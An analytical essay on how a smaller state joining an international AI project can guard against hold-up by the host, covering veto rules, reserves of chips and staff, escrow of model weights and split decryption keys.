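Hart and Moore warn that their argument against two vetoes assumes people invest in their own skills, which they take with them when they leave. The argument may fail if people invest in a physical asset instead. For example, if two people build something to sell and one of them will own it, the other has no reason to work on it. A trained model is more like this jointly built asset than like the chef's cooking skills, because the work of B's engineers stays in the weights after they leave.

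Schmitz (2013), in *Investments in physical capital, relationship-specificity, and the property rights approach*, works out when joint control is better than sole ownership. Suppose partners A and B improve an asset that would keep 80% of its value if they fell out. A sole owner then keeps 90 cents of every dollar its own work adds, while the other partner keeps 10 cents of every dollar it adds. Under joint control, where both have a veto, each keeps 50 cents. If B's work is 70% as productive as A's, joint control is better once the asset would keep more than about 68% of its value without the partner. Trained weights could easily keep that much, at least until they become outdated. If B's work is less than about 58% as productive, A should own the asset however much value it would keep.

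The partners may also be able to choose how useful the asset will be if they separate. Schmitz finds that the more productive party should then be the sole owner, but that the partners should make the asset less valuable outside the relationship. In the 70% case, it should keep only about 34% of its value there. An AI project could leave the host in charge but make the model hard to run without the joining party, for instance by splitting the key that decrypts the weights among several holders, who must combine their parts to use it. This supports the earlier conclusion that limiting the host's fallback is worth as much to B as improving B's own.

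Shared control may also discourage a host from preparing for a split. *A Theory of Joint Asset Ownership* (Cai 2003) concludes that joint ownership is best when work for the partnership competes with work that would be useful elsewhere. A host that could keep using the joint model after a split might assign its best engineers to adapting it for its own agencies. It would have less reason to do that if it couldn't use the model alone.

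Müller and Schmitz (2016), in *Transaction costs and the property rights approach*, add that a bad fallback can make parties more willing to negotiate. Suppose A would have to spend 15 on preparing for talks after the handover. With a fallback of 70, A would gain only 12.5 from an agreement, so it would let the project end and leave B with 5. If a joint veto limits A's fallback to 40, A would gain 27.5 from an agreement, so it would negotiate. Müller and Schmitz link this to evidence that firms are more likely to form joint ventures for complex research than for manufacturing or marketing.

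All these models are used to find the arrangement that produces the most total value, on the assumption that the parties can compensate one another at signing. B also has to consider its own share. A joint veto that holds A's fallback at 40 would give B 32.5 after renegotiation. With that veto, B would do as badly as under A's sole control only if the project's value fell from 100 to 70. B can therefore reasonably want a veto even if it makes the project slower and less productive.

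The partners might even want less investment. Hart and Moore note that hold-up can be useful when parties would otherwise invest too much, and that separating assets that work best together may then make sense. This could apply to an agreement meant to slow dangerous AI development.

### Weights, data centres, rules and deployment

**Weights.** Giving B a copy of the weights improves B's fallback without weakening A's. The copy is much less useful if B no longer has people who can work with it. Similarly, in Hart's example, the power plant's owner gains little from buying the coal mine if nobody can replace the mine's manager. If the agreement forbids separate copies for safety reasons, B should ask for a technical arrangement that prevents A from using the weights without B.

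Weights and chips are of little use without each other, so property-rights theory would normally put them under one owner. That reduces the number of parties who can hold up the project, but it gives all of that power to the party hosting them. If party A instead holds the chips and party B has to help unlock the weights, each depends on the other. Either can then stop the project, which a government that relies on the model for cyber defence may find unacceptable.

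**Data centres.** The chips, the building and the power supply are also useless without one another. If B is due a tenth of the compute, it should therefore try to control one complete data centre out of ten, with its own staff and electricity and preferably on its own territory. With a tenth of the chips in each of A's buildings, B would own the same share on paper, but A could exclude it from all of them.

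**The rules the model follows.** Developers write a specification of how a model should behave and whose instructions it should obey. A host could change it so that the model put the host's agencies first or refused certain requests from B. Giving both sides a veto over changes does relatively little harm here, because the existing rules stay in force if they can't agree. Urgent safety restrictions need an exception, which B could accept if the restrictions apply equally to the host.

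**Deployment.** The partners should separate the decision to release a model from the decision to suspend one member's access. A majority can reasonably decide on a release, since giving every member a veto would let each demand something for its consent. Suspension is the host's most obvious means of hold-up, so the host should not be able to order it alone. A useful rule would require any safety suspension to cover the host's own agencies too. Under that rule, the US government would have shared the burden of its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models.

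These rules give B a right, but A may still physically control the AI. Hart and Moore assume that the parties can enforce whatever division of control they agree on. That assumption may not hold between states, so B should ask, for each asset, what would physically prevent A from ignoring the agreement.

### Testing a voting scheme

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, makes a proposal specific enough to test, though MacAskill warns that many of its details are probably wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, roughly those that don't train frontier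 models without permission. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

Votes are allocated by equity, except that companies have no votes. A simple majority settles most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Permission for a member to train a large model outside the project seems to be one of these matters, because the draft treaty attached to the note requires such permission but doesn't list it among the major decisions. If so, a member that wanted to restore some independent capability would need US consent.

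Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These decisions include deployment, limits on the model's rules, the release of weights and amendments to the treaty. Whether the United States could make them alone depends on which shares count.

| Which shares carry votes | US share of the votes | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, because countries buy the whole 23% | 52% | No |
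| All except half of the 23%, which companies buy | 58.8% | No |
| All except the 23%, because companies buy it or nobody has yet | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | Yes |

The third row assumes that shares without a voting owner drop out of the count, which gives the United States 52 of 77 votes. The draft treaty doesn't specify whether they do. It also leaves unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, which accounts for the difference between the last two rows. If unsold shares don't count, the United States might be able to amend the treaty alone from the first day.

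Even in the first row, the other founders would have little protection. They need more than a third of the votes to block an amendment but have only 15%. With the countries in good standing, they would have 25%, so they would still need the support of some later buyers. The United States can block any major decision by itself.

The main text of the note also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, a safeguard that the draft treaty omits. That means six of the nine, so any four could block a decision. This would be a real limit on the host, and a founder should insist on having it in the treaty. But it wouldn't let a single founder protect its own terms. If B were one of the eight smaller founders, it would need three allies every time, and the host could offer each of them something to change sides.

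Forethought defends the American majority mainly as necessary to get the United States to join. That may be right, and Hart and Moore's theory gives some support for an American majority if nobody can build the project without the United States. But the Netherlands might be indispensable too, because it makes lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. In the theory, ownership makes no difference when every party is indispensable, since each can stop the others anyway. The Dutch would then get more protection from being able to withhold machines than from a share of about 2%.

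A narrow individual veto would help a member with less leverage. The treaty could bar any amendment that reduces a member's access, computing or exit rights unless that member agrees. Under the usual default in treaty law, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so a two-thirds clause removes a protection that members would otherwise have. Extending the veto to every subject would be a mistake, because any one of the nine founders could then hold up the rest.

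A second chamber is another option. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that inspired Forethought's plan, gave members votes in proportion to their investment and use, but also had a chamber with one vote per country. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes this arrangement and notes that American dominance of Intelsat gradually declined. An AI project may not last long enough for a similar shift. The draft treaty is only an interim arrangement, which members must replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. They might then have to renegotiate everything just when the smaller members have the least to fall back on.

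### Shares without physical control

Iran's stake in Eurodif shows that a share in a plant may not secure its output when another state controls it. Eurodif was a multinational company that enriched uranium at Tricastin in southern France. In the 1970s the Shah's government lent $1 billion towards the plant and acquired an indirect stake of about 10%, which was meant to give it a tenth of the output. After the revolution of 1979, Iran cancelled much of its nuclear programme and stopped paying. When it later wanted enriched uranium, France refused to supply it. The two governments argued about the loan until they settled in 1991. Iran got money back and kept its stake, but it never received enriched uranium from the plant.

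This isn't a clear case of hold-up, since Iran had broken off its own payments and France had security reasons for refusing. But it shows that a party can recover its money and still not get what it joined for. Hart and Moore draw a similar distinction between the right to control an asset and the right to a share of its profits.

Bostrom's own proposal relies much more on profit rights. One or more companies would develop AGI, and investors around the world, including foreign governments, could buy their shares. Much of the investors' protection would come from established property law. Rich and powerful people in many countries would own shares, which would give them a personal reason to oppose a seizure. The host government would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. The company could also place some data centres and intellectual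 property abroad, so a government would not get everything by seizing the company.

An investor that keeps its own AI programme is less exposed to hold-up than B, because it risks its money but still has a fallback. This advantage is smaller in the single-company version, because the host would hinder competitors and the company might buy them up. A country that exchanged its leading laboratory for shares would be in much the same position as B.

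A buyer of those shares should check what percentage of the votes they carry before looking at their percentage of the equity. To show how profit and control could be separated, Bostrom describes three classes of stock with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Someone who held 1% of all the shares, all in the top class, would have 91% of the votes if every other share were in the bottom class. Bostrom gives these numbers only as an illustration and would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread.

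The larger weakness is that protection against expropriation doesn't guarantee access to the AI. The host government could leave foreign shareholders' property intact and still forbid the company to sell its best models abroad. Bostrom accepts that this could happen, and that rival states may keep their own programmes because of it. He also thinks AI companies could be more vulnerable to nationalisation than defence contractors, since their profits would be more tempting and they would create fewer jobs. His model suits a party that mainly wants a share of the wealth from AI. A government that needs the system for its own defence would need a separate, enforceable guarantee of supply.

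### Making the host give something up

In *Contracting States* (2009), the political scientists Alexander Cooley and Hendrik Spruyt apply similar ideas to states that hand over part of their sovereignty. They distinguish the right to use an asset from the right to control it, and they treat many transfers between states as incomplete contracts. For example, a foreign navy may use a port for decades while the host country remains sovereign over it and can ask for more when the lease expires. Leaving the final terms open can help states reach an agreement they couldn't otherwise make, but it favours whoever controls the asset when they renegotiate.

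This suggests that a joining party should, where it can, keep control of its assets and lend only their use. B could keep its chips in its own data centre and lease their computing time to the joint project. A would then have to ask B to renew the lease, and B could switch the chips back to its own work if the talks failed. The arrangement is unsuitable if the agreement is meant to leave only one party able to train frontier models, though it could still work if inspectors checked what the chips were doing during the lease.

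Chad Rector's *Federations* (2009) asks why states sometimes give up their independence altogether when an alliance or a customs union could bring many of the same benefits. He argues that some states would be too exposed to extortion in a looser arrangement. These states insist on a federation because it makes their stronger partners give up independence as well.

Few governments would form a federation to build AI, but B can make a more limited demand of the same kind. It could require A to merge its national laboratories into the joint project and put their staff, chips and models under the same shared control as B's. A would then find it harder to leave with a fallback of 70. If A keeps a separate programme that can absorb the joint project's results, B remains exposed even with an equal vote.

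## Decide what capacity to keep

A host that keeps its own programme can leave the joint project with little loss, so party B has good reason to keep some capacity too. This could range from a small team to a working laboratory. A larger reserve would let party B rebuild faster, but it costs more and looks more like preparation for breaking the agreement.

### Four forms of reserve

**A trained core staff.** Without its experienced people, B might need eight and a half years to rebuild instead of five, which would make rebuilding no longer worth the cost. The main reason to keep a core staff is therefore to stop B's fallback from dropping from 5 to zero. Salaries are cheap compared with chips, but the team needs real work, such as safety research, to stay in practice.

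Inspectors can't seal what people know, so they would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. This may be manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

**B can keep an older model working.** It keeps the weights and enough chips to run them, so its ministries can use that model if the host suspends access. Storing the weights costs almost nothing. A cluster of 16 H100s (a common Nvidia data-centre chip) cost about $500,000 in 2025, but a whole government would need many more chips.

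Inspectors would have to confirm that these chips run the old model and don't train a new one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider limits on data connections especially promising. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow link to the outside. The link would be fast enough to carry a model's text but too slow for training a model across many such groups, which requires moving much more data.

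**Sealed chips on home soil.** B stores chips in a finished data centre on its own territory and disconnects the power. At the 2025 price, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million, plus the building. The chips would earn nothing and would become obsolete as newer ones came out. This reserve should be the easiest to check, since inspectors can count the chips, fit seals and install cameras. Any use is a violation, so inspectors don't have to work out what a computation is for.

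**A smaller permitted programme.** B continues to train models below an agreed size. This option probably costs the most and is the hardest to check. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre records everything its chips do, and inspectors re-run some of the recorded jobs on computers both sides trust. The inspectors then check that the unexplained chip time is too short for a prohibited training run. In 2024 most verification techniques like this still needed years of development, although physical access could often substitute for them.

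The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how small a permitted programme might be. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A third country's programme would depend on two governments, either of which might want something in return for its approval.

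### What the reserve is worth to B

The table below applies the earlier rebuild assumptions to a party that leaves after two years. The smaller programme advances at half the leaders' speed. Each year of rebuilding takes 3 off B's original fallback of 20, because B loses 2 in benefits and spends 1.

| What B keeps | Years to regain its old position | B's fallback (b) | B's share after renegotiation, before paying for the reserve |
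|---|---|---|---|
| Core staff | 5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| Core staff and an older model | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Core staff, an older model and sealed chips | 2 | 14 | 22 |
| All of these and a smaller programme | 1 | 17 | 23.5 |

If hold-up is certain, only the packages with sealed chips can leave B better off than the 20 it had alone. To do that, the first must cost less than 2 and the second less than 3.5.

Suppose B finds a reserve that raises b from 5 to 15 at a cost of 2. B would get 22.5 after renegotiation, or 20.5 after paying for the reserve, so it can join no matter how likely hold-up is. A should be willing to allow the reserve, because even after renegotiation A would get 77.5, compared with 40 if B stayed out.

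B pays the 2 for the reserve whether or not A reopens the terms, but the reserve adds 5 to B's share only if A does, so it is worth having only if the probability of hold-up is above 0.4. If half of all hold-up attempts break up the project, the reserve's average benefit per attempt rises to 7.5 and the threshold falls to about 0.27.

Under the other bargaining rule, where an outside option counts only if a party would really take it, the reserve leaves B's share at 30, or 28 after paying for the reserve.

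Keeping engineers at home also lowers the joint project's value, because they aren't working on it. If their absence reduced that value by 5, B's share after renegotiation would fall by 2.5, and the 20.5 would become 18. B could reduce this loss by rotating its engineers between the project and home.

### The conflict with the agreement's purpose

A reserve that lets B restart after a hold-up also lets it restart to cheat. A reserve of 10,000 H100s running at half their rated speed would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three days. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, would need about four years at the same speed.

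Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If governments dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. The draft lets countries keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and relies on inspection and enforcement to stop a breakout.

Nuclear strategists have argued about the same problem. In *The Abolition* (1984), Jonathan Schell proposed "weaponless deterrence," in which states would give up their nuclear weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them within weeks. A state would gain little by rearming if its rivals could quickly do the same. Michael Mazarr's *Virtual Nuclear Arsenals* (1995) proposed a less complete version, in which states would ban assembled, ready-to-use weapons but could keep the components.

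Thomas Schelling was much less hopeful. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), he described a dozen or so countries with plans to rearm at short notice and to strike one another's facilities first. In that world, every crisis could become nuclear, because whoever rebuilt a few weapons first could coerce or attack the rest.

The disagreement depends largely on how much advantage a head start gives. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, several countries with sealed data centres would have reason to race as soon as they suspected one another. If the lead is not decisive, their ability to restart should discourage any of them from leaving the agreement. Schell's argument also requires the reserve to survive an attack, which is doubtful for a large data centre whose location every inspector knows.

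The conflict is limited because protection against hold-up doesn't require secrecy or great speed. B is reasonably safe if it can restart openly over a year or two, whereas a partner that cheats has to get far ahead before anyone reacts. The partners could therefore require seals that raise an alarm immediately and two months' notice before B opens them. In the sealed-chip example, the wait would lengthen the rebuild from 24 months to 28 and reduce B's share after renegotiation by only 0.5.

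### Why the time to respond shrinks

An unused reserve can become more dangerous during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower, six months apart, that stop improving their AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. This is longer than the original six-month gap because most of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

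After a one-year pause, the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after a two-year pause only 5.7 months, because it would restart with more computing power. The leader would still be just as far ahead, but it would have less time to detect a secret advance and respond.

Gan then works out how long both countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring. In the example, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret advance that the other doesn't answer. A country that cheats and is caught in time ends up in the race, so it gains nothing on average by cheating once the chance of timely detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

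Neither country would spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from restraint. At the assumed price, spending that much gives a 32% chance of detection only if there are at least 6.9 months to detect the advance. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that the countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

The 18.9 months assume that:

- computing power doubles every six months;
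- monitoring costs 27 per unit in the model;
- the leader can restart without delay;
- a secret advance by the leader always leaves 12 months to respond;
- the planned pause lasts 36 months.

Gan chose the countries' payoffs for illustration. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the date to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If computing power doubles every three months, or if restarting takes two months, the date comes earlier, at month 10.9. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, so the two could not sustain an agreement at the assumed monitoring cost.

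The date is therefore a poor guide to how long a real pause would last, but the reason the window shrinks applies more generally. The 32% standard is low, since about two out of three secret advances would still succeed. A government that fears a single breakout would want much more monitoring, so the time would run out sooner.

This suggests fixing the number and type of chips in B's reserve at signing. That would stop the growth that drives Gan's result, but better algorithms could still let the same chips do more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, the sealed chips could do work that would have taken nine times as many at signing. To keep the reserve's capability from growing, the agreement would also have to restrict research on better algorithms.

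### Who gains by leaving first

The advantage of leaving first also depends on whether the chips only report violations or prevent them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies chips with a secure processor attached. In a verification agreement, the processor provides evidence of what the chip is doing but doesn't restrict it. In a ruleset agreement, the processor blocks prohibited computations, and members can change the rules only together.

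Aarne and Petrie set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of winning an AI race at 1.5. They assume that losing is worth nothing and that a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Breaking the agreement first is then worth more than cooperating only if the chance of winning is above about 74%, since 1.5 × 0.9 × that chance must be more than 1.

They conclude that a verification agreement probably gives the first defector the smallest advantage. The others can use their chips without restriction once they detect the violation, so the defector's chance of winning should stay fairly close to 50%. In a ruleset agreement, a state might secretly learn to disable the blocks on its chips and then race ahead while its rivals are still trying to unlock theirs.

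Verification is also risky because it leaves large amounts of unrestricted computing power in place. If the agreement collapsed, everyone could turn to the forbidden methods at once, much as Schelling feared. Aarne and Petrie add that a ruleset would be safer if a few hours of prohibited computing could bring a decisive advantage, but in 2025 they did not find that scenario very plausible.

Their calculation assumes that the other side can still compete, but a party that has disarmed may be unable to. If B has no capacity left, A might have a 95% chance of winning after leaving. Leaving would then be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.28 to A, so A would leave. If B's reserve reduced that chance to 70%, leaving would be worth 0.95, and A would stay. On these figures, the reserve protects the agreement as well as B, which supports Schell's side of the argument.

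B also needs to know who can lock its retained chips. Aarne and Petrie consider chip-use rules that expire, perhaps every three months, unless all the major members approve an update. A member could demand concessions by refusing to sign and letting everyone's chips shut down. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller group extend the existing rules, or having the chips revert to a basic set of permitted uses. Without such a safeguard, another member could disable B's reserve even if the chips were in B's own capital.

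### Chips at home or in a common pool

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each country gathers its chips in monitored facilities on its own territory. This appears to suit B, since B keeps physical control of its chips. But a withdrawing state must help neutralise its chip clusters over 12 months, according to a post by the drafters' organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If the state then tried to build superintelligence, the others could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks, or seizure of its hardware.

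B could therefore use its reserve if the whole agreement collapsed, but not after a lawful exit. A partner that reopened the terms would know this. The hold-up risk is smaller than in a joint project because the draft also stops the strongest members from advancing, but B would still depend on them for approvals and any shared computing.

The alternative is to pool most frontier chips at a few sites under an international body. No member could then quietly restart at home, but B would lose its fallback along with its chips. A multi-sovereign version is meant to compensate by giving members joint control of remote off-switches. A minority of perhaps 30% could shut down the computing, and the sites would be far from cities so that a state could destroy them as a last resort without killing many people.

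If such a switch held A's fallback at 40, B would get 32.5 after renegotiation, compared with 20.5 with its own reserve. But B would need enough allies to reach 30%, and the host must not be able to disable the switch. The same minority could also threaten to stop the project unless the others paid. Aarne and Petrie think lagging states could use a similar arrangement, in which each bloc can disable much of the others' computing, to bargain for a slower pace or shared technology.

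B can reasonably ask to keep sealed chips at home if the partners mainly want to share the cost and benefits of AI. If the agreement is meant to stop dangerous development, they will probably refuse, and B may have to settle for a core staff and an older model. That would leave B with 19 after a hold-up, before paying for the reserve, so B would also need limits on what A could do without B.

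## Put weights, chips and money in escrow

If the partners won't let party B keep sealed chips at home, they may still agree to put them in escrow, where a third party holds an asset and releases it only on agreed conditions. Companies often do this with software. A firm that licenses a payroll program, for example, usually gets a working copy without the source code, which programmers need to repair or change the program. The supplier therefore deposits the source code with an escrow agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program.

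Such deposits are common in contracts for important business software. Reliable public figures on releases are hard to find, but customers probably claim a deposit only rarely, since most suppliers stay in business. A low number of releases wouldn't show that escrow works well, because some deposits are out of date or incomplete, and a customer that never tests its deposit won't find out until it needs it.

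An escrow has five parts: the asset, the holder, the release conditions, someone to judge when those conditions apply, and something that stops others from seizing the asset or pressuring the holder. When the asset is a payroll program, courts and contract law largely provide the last two, but governments would have to arrange both themselves.

The escrow would also need different release conditions. Ordinary software escrow typically releases the deposit when the supplier goes bankrupt, so it does little against a supplier that triples its fee. Party B needs a condition that doesn't depend on Party A's motives, for example that B's access has stayed below the agreed level for 30 days for any reason. Party A could still demand more, but if it carried out a threat to restrict access, B would get the deposit.

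### Iranian uranium in Turkey

In 2009 Iran had to decide whether to give up an asset before receiving what its partners had promised. A research reactor in Tehran that made medical isotopes was running out of fuel. The Vienna Group (France, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA) proposed that Iran send 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium to Russia in one batch. Russia would enrich it further and France would make it into reactor fuel.

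Crail reports in *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran* that Iran agreed in principle but then said it needed "100 percent guarantees" that the fuel would arrive. Iran suggested swapping the uranium for the fuel simultaneously on Iranian soil, or in small batches. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed holding the uranium in escrow in Turkey instead.

Iran, Turkey and Brazil adopted this idea in the Tehran Declaration of 17 May 2010 (Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Declaration of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs*, 2010). Iran would deposit the 1,200 kg in Turkey within a month of an agreement with the Vienna Group, which would deliver 120 kg of fuel within a year. The uranium would remain Iran's property, and both Iran and the IAEA could send observers to monitor it. If the other side broke the terms, Turkey would return the uranium "swiftly and unconditionally"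 at Iran's request.

The exchange never took place. France, Russia and the United States responded with a list of nine concerns, which MR Online's *A Lesson in Bad Faith* reproduces from a Reuters report. Three were about the escrow itself:

- Iran could decide on its own that the others had broken the terms and demand its uranium back. Under the earlier escrow proposal, it could do so only if the fuel didn't arrive.
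- The uranium would be Iran's property, whereas the IAEA had proposed to keep custody of it.
- Nothing in the declaration settled what would happen to the uranium after Iran received the fuel.

The negotiators could probably have solved these problems. Ownership and custody are compatible, since a depositor normally still owns an asset that somebody else holds. The IAEA could have judged whether the fuel had arrived, which is easy to observe. The return clause was a more serious problem because it protected Iran so fully that the deposit gave the other side little assurance.

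Two more concerns were about dates, and the remaining four were about Iran's wider nuclear programme, which was probably the main obstacle. In October 2009 the 1,200 kg was about 75% of Iran's low-enriched uranium. Crail's *Iranian Fuel Swap Still Up for Discussion* reports that by May 2010 Iran had an estimated 2,427 kg, so the same deposit covered only about half. Iran had also begun enriching uranium to 20% and said it would continue even if the exchange went ahead. American officials thought Iran only wanted to avoid sanctions. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on 9 June, hours after the Vienna Group delivered its concerns. Brazil and Turkey voted against them, according to Iran Watch's *Statements by National Governments Regarding the Adoption of UN Security Council Resolution*.

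The mediators had also negotiated without the governments that would have to supply the fuel. In an April letter, President Obama had urged Brazil to promote the escrow. Brazil's foreign minister said nobody had told him the deal depended on ending 20% enrichment. American officials disputed this and said the letter was never meant to set out a full position. If B and a friendly third country draft an escrow by themselves, they could have the same problem with the host.

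Kurdistan24's *IAEA Chief Reveals Kazakhstan's Willingness to Take Iran's Nuclear Stockpile* describes a similar proposal from 2026, with Kazakhstan ready to take about 440 kg of Iranian uranium, by then enriched to 60%. But Iran's security chief said in October that none of it would leave the country, according to The Korea Times' *Iran security chief rejects moving enriched uranium out of country* (2026), and he repeated this in November. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran in February, during nuclear negotiations. A neutral holder can reassure a party that it will get its asset back, but can't protect the party from its opponents in the meantime.

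### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan already hosts a reserve of low-enriched uranium that works more like insurance. The IAEA owns and controls the uranium and keeps it at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen. The stock reached its full 90 tonnes in December 2019. The IAEA says this is typically enough for one full load of a 1,000-megawatt reactor or three partial reloads.

A member state can apply for uranium if exceptional circumstances have cut off a power plant's supply and the state can't get more from the market, another government or anyone else. The state must also have a comprehensive inspection agreement with the IAEA and be complying with it. The agency's director general decides whether the request meets criteria approved by its board.

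This avoids the Tehran dispute over returning the uranium, because the agency both owns the stock and judges the requests. Members also give up nothing to be eligible, and the IAEA states that the bank doesn't affect their right to build their own fuel facilities. But the reserve is small. It could help one or two countries whose suppliers had cut them off, but with more than 400 power reactors in the world, it couldn't replace a major supplier. According to NucNet, donors gave $150 million to cover an estimated 20 years, or $7.5 million a year.

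An AI agreement could set up a similar reserve, with a neutral body running a data centre and a licensed model for members that had lost access. This would be more expensive to maintain because the model would need regular replacement, whereas uranium bought in 2019 is still useful. The reserve would also have to supply everything a member needed. Enriched uranium has to be made into fuel before a reactor can use it, and in 2010 only Argentina and France could make fuel for the Tehran reactor. Similarly, B would need chips to run a model.

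B should also check who appoints the judge. The main supplier states sit on the IAEA's board. If the host had similar influence over an AI reserve, it might be able to block both B's normal access and B's backup.

### How a split key works

For model weights, the partners can split the decryption key among several holders instead of relying on one. In the standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, it takes a set number of holders to recover the key.

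Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks 3 at random and hides the key in the line 7 + 3x. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the line has the values 10, 13 and 16. Dividing each by 11 and keeping only the remainder (working modulo 11) gives 10, 2 and 5. Each holder gets one of these remainders as a share, along with its x.

Two points determine a line. The first two shares differ by 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so going back one step from the first share gives 10 − 3 = 7, the key. The first and third shares differ by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, or 3 per step, so their holders also get 7. The second and third shares differ by 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from the second gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11.

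One share reveals nothing about the key. The first holder knows that the line has the value 10 at x = 1, but exactly one such line exists for every possible key from 0 to 10. Real keys have dozens of digits, so they can't realistically be guessed.

If A, B and a neutral country C each held a share, B and C could unlock a deposited model after A had cut B off. But A and C could also unlock it without B. In practice, C would then decide disputes between A and B, and A might buy its cooperation.

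### Six founders to unlock, four to block

MacAskill's plan for a project with nine founding members would, if technically feasible, give each founder part of the key and require two-thirds of them to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Forethought presents this as a guard against the United States taking over the project. In Shamir's scheme, a curve with six unknown numbers would replace the line, so any six founders could recover the key, but five would learn nothing about it.

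The United States would have 52% of the equity but only one of the nine shares of the decryption key. Together with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, it would have five, which is too few to unlock the weights. They would need at least one of the four chip-supply countries (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany), so those four could block decryption by themselves. The other eight founders could unlock the weights without the United States.

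This restrains the host but creates another opportunity for hold-up. Any four of the smaller founders could refuse to unlock a new model until they got something in return, although they would together hold only about 7.5% of the equity. B might be one of the four, or it might lose access because of a dispute it had no part in. If four founders lost or destroyed their shares of the key, nobody could recover it.

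How much this matters depends on how often the project needs the key. If the founders unlock a model once and it then runs for years, they have few chances to make demands, but the host also needs them less. If the project needs their shares every three months, B is better protected, but every founder has four chances a year to hold up the others. A reasonable compromise would let an approved model restart automatically in an approved data centre, but require six founders to agree before anyone copies it, moves it or loads a new version.

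### Where encryption stops helping

Running a model normally requires decrypted weights on some computer. Training does too, so the host may have had the weights before anyone encrypted them. If A makes a copy, nobody can take it back, and the split key then protects only later versions.

In the running example, B gets 32.5 after renegotiation if a split key holds A's fallback at 40, but only 17.5 if A has secretly kept a copy. If B thinks there is an even chance that A will have a copy by the time of a dispute, its expected payoff is 25.

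Weights are harder to copy if they are kept in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even its operator shouldn't be able to read. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute tested an Anthropic model with secret questions about biology. OpenMined, a non-profit, placed the model and the questions in an enclave. The institute couldn't see the weights, Anthropic couldn't see the questions, and the evaluation took less than two hours once both were in place.

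The trial doesn't show that an enclave would keep out a government that owns the building. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a model may require breaking into only one device. They suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc, or having each bloc build the enclosures for its rival's chips.

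*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a design in which no participant ever has the full weights. Each one processes only part of the model, and the parts keep changing so that pieces saved at different times don't fit together. This could eventually remove the need to decrypt a whole model in one place. But the design assumes that the computing power required is much greater than any participant or group of attackers can provide. That is a poor assumption when one host has most of the project's chips.

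Even a secure deposit loses value as the frontier advances. Suppose B has kept a core staff, leaves after two years, needs 12 months to build a data centre and then advances at twice the leaders' speed. If the model in escrow dates from the signing, B needs four years to regain its old position. If A must deposit its latest model every six months, the deposit is at most six months old when B leaves and 18 months old when the data centre is ready. B then needs at most 30 months, 12 to build and 18 to catch up. The newer deposit raises B's fallback from 8 to 12.5, and its share after renegotiation from 19 to 21.25.

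B would have to check that A had deposited the right model. It could use the method from the Anthropic trial and run its own secret questions on both the deposited model and the one in daily use. A large difference in scores would suggest that A had deposited a weaker version, and B would find this out before it needed the model.

### What to deposit

| Asset | Cost of leaving it in escrow | How quickly it loses value | What B needs in order to use it |
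|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Low, if it earns interest | Slowly | Someone willing to sell it chips or computing |
| Sealed chips | High, because they do no work | Over a few years | A data centre, power and staff |
| An older model | Almost none, because the project keeps its own copy | Within months or a few years | Chips and some staff |
| Training code and written records | Almost none | Within months or a few years | People who understand them |

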